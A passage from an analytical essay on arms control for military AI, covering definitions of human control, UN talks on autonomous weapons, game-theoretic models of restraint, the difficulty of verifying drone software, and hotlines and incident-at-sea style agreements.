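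A state's claim to keep humans in control depends heavily on how it defines human control. According to one account, Russia's Perimeter system, once switched on, sends launch orders without further human approval. Even if that is true, Russia could claim human control because a leader switched the system on, and a state could make the same argument for almost any machine.

The pledges still have some value. An officer who objects to an automated launch system can cite them, and a government that openly built one would have to explain why it had broken its word. But the pledges provide no way to find out whether a government has built such a system in secret.

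### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

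The drafters will have to choose between existing phrases that sound alike. The Cove, an Australian Army website, collects several of them.

| Who uses it | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Britain | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| 42 states at the UN talks in September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

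"Control" suggests that a person can still change what happens, while "judgment" could end when an officer switches the weapon on. But none of these phrases specifies how much time or information a person needs, so two states could accept the same phrase and build very different weapons.

China has told the UN talks that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would not meet this definition, so the ban would cover few of the weapons that armies want to build.

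Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to limit AI's role in strategic decisions. A rule that a person must approve each target, for example, wouldn't apply to software that wrongly attributes a cyberattack to a state or recommends that a cabinet go to war.

### Why restraint is hard to agree on

The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior US defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. NSPM-11 says those competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A Chinese or Russian official could read the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and draw the same conclusion about the United States.

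A simple game shows how this can go wrong. Two states each choose whether to automate attacks or keep people in charge of them. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A automates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, because it carries the least risk of an accidental war. The worst outcome for either is to be the slower side. If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability *q*, then restraint is worth 4*q* to A on average, and automating is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A should show restraint only if

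4*q* > 2 + *q*, or equivalently *q* > 2/3.

A state that is 60% sure its rival won't automate will therefore automate, even though it would prefer that neither did. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

Inspection can make each side more confident in the other and limit the damage from misplaced trust. If A would discover B's automation early enough to catch up partly, so that being the slower side is worth 1 instead of 0, A needs to be only 50% sure that B won't automate.

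The problem is worse if automating against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by automating, no matter what the other does, and more trust only makes cheating more tempting. An agreement can still work if cheats are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a state that is caught gets 2, because its rival automates as well. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, where *d* is the chance of being caught. This is less than the 4 from mutual restraint only when *d* is above one-third.

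Nuclear launch probably resembles the first game. A state whose missile submarines can survive an attack gains little from a machine that fires a few minutes sooner. Drone swarms look more like the second game, because the faster swarm may destroy the slower one. This may partly explain why governments have made promises about nuclear launch but resist firm limits on drones.

### Missiles and software

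Arms control has often depended on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty prohibited the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Their warheads emitted different patterns of neutrons, and experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart with little disruption to the base.

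Nothing comparable exists for an AI system. Two identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval. The South Korean sentry robot reportedly had an automatic mode, and an inspector who photographed the robot could not tell which mode its operators would use in a war.

Software is also much easier to hide than a missile. Suppose a state has secretly put banned software on 25 of its 500 drones. Inspectors who examine 20 drones at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 25, well over the one-third needed to deter cheating in the example above. But the chance falls almost to zero if the state can reinstall the approved software in the hours before a visit, then put the banned version back that evening.

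A state also has a good military reason to stop inspectors from reading its software, even if it isn't cheating, because a rival who knows how a drone recognises its targets can learn how to deceive it. Even full access might not settle whether the state is cheating. According to the paper, methods for working out what happens inside a neural network aren't mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

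Rivals could partly check some limits. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program, and compare it on later visits without reading the program itself. A match would show that the inspected drone was running the approved version, but not how that version would behave in battle or what was stored elsewhere. Physical limits are easier to inspect. If a munition can't arm until a person turns a key, inspectors can examine the lock, though the owner could rewire it after they leave.

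The paper also cites three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, AI doesn't need comparable physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. Training the most advanced models does take huge data centres that satellites can see, which narrows the second difference. But rivals can't tell from a data centre's size whether an army has removed an approval step from a drone.

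The paper concludes that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing ways to verify limits on military AI. It is right that diplomats can't invent these tools alone, and that even willing governments could do little without them. But researchers can't make governments willing to accept limits. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, even though nuclear weapons are far easier to count than software.

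Without inspections, governments learn about each other's rules partly from the press. In June, Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reported to Chinese readers that a revised US targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions under human control, whereas people start them now. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarising Western reports, so the article is weak evidence about the doctrine, though better evidence of what foreign audiences hear about American restraint.

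### Making restraint believable

A state might try to reassure its rivals without letting them inspect anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to develop AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Its adversaries might fear for their survival and attack before that happened, so the United States would need to make a believable commitment not to use such AI to threaten their existence. By contrast, a state making an automated nuclear threat wants its rival to believe that it will attack.

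One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise that exceeds the gain from breaking it. For example, a government can announce the promise publicly so that it loses its reputation if it breaks it. If a state would lose 20 units by breaking a promise and gain 15 from a quick automated attack, the promise is believable. If AI raises the possible gain to 500, the same promise is hardly believable. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited.

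The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change, either because it gets new leaders or because power changes the ones it has. For example, one US administration revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and issued a memorandum on AI in national security in 2024. The next administration ordered a rewrite of the directive and rescinded the memorandum within about 20 months of its publication, so a foreign government would have been mistaken to rely on either.

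Patell and Guest therefore also look at steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, whatever later leaders want. Some wouldn't need major technical breakthroughs. For example, the government could change who inside it may use the most powerful systems and how, or the rules that guide a model's behaviour could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Other steps depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

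The proposal about model rules looks weak after the Anthropic dispute. A foreign government can't tell which rules the military's version of a model follows, and it has just seen the Pentagon punish a company for insisting on limits. A law that Congress passed in public would be more convincing, because changing it would take time and other countries would notice.

Patell and Guest's best point is that reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose an adversary would attack only if it were more than 40% sure that the United States would otherwise destroy it. Measures that lowered its estimate from 50% to 35% would prevent that war, even if much distrust remained. Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but they argue that adversaries will in practice be unsure, which makes the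 task easier.

Their proposals address fears about a government's intentions, so they would help less with accidents. For example, a state can sincerely promise never to attack, but its autonomous patrol boat could still mistake a fishing vessel for a threat.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

Some agreements need little inspection because each side can see whether the other complies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and points to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of caps on weapons. It cites 2020 work by Michael Horowitz and colleagues that recommends these measures for the leading AI powers.

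The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful model from the Cold War. Throughout the 1960s, the two countries' ships and aircraft had harassed each other at sea, and some of the ships had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to discuss violations. The agreement didn't limit the number of ships or require inspections, and a captain who saw the other side aim a gun at his ship knew at once that it had broken the rules.

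A similar agreement could cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It might require them to keep a minimum distance from another state's crewed ships, carry markings that show they are uncrewed, and turn away when given an agreed signal. Crews and radar operators could check all of this without knowing anything about the software. A state could also promise to report a malfunction within an hour, but its rival would have to decide whether to believe the report, since a state could falsely blame a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

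Hotlines help leaders sort out such claims. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline needs no inspection, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

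A hotline is also slow compared with machines. In the earlier example of two navies with automatic responses, the fighting intensified almost 11-fold in about four minutes. Two governments could hardly find the right officials in that time. They would need to agree beforehand that both sides' systems would stop attacking for, say, 30 minutes after certain events, such as the first exchange of fire between uncrewed vessels, so that leaders could talk. Each side could tell whether the other had stopped firing, but not whether it was using the pause to prepare another attack.
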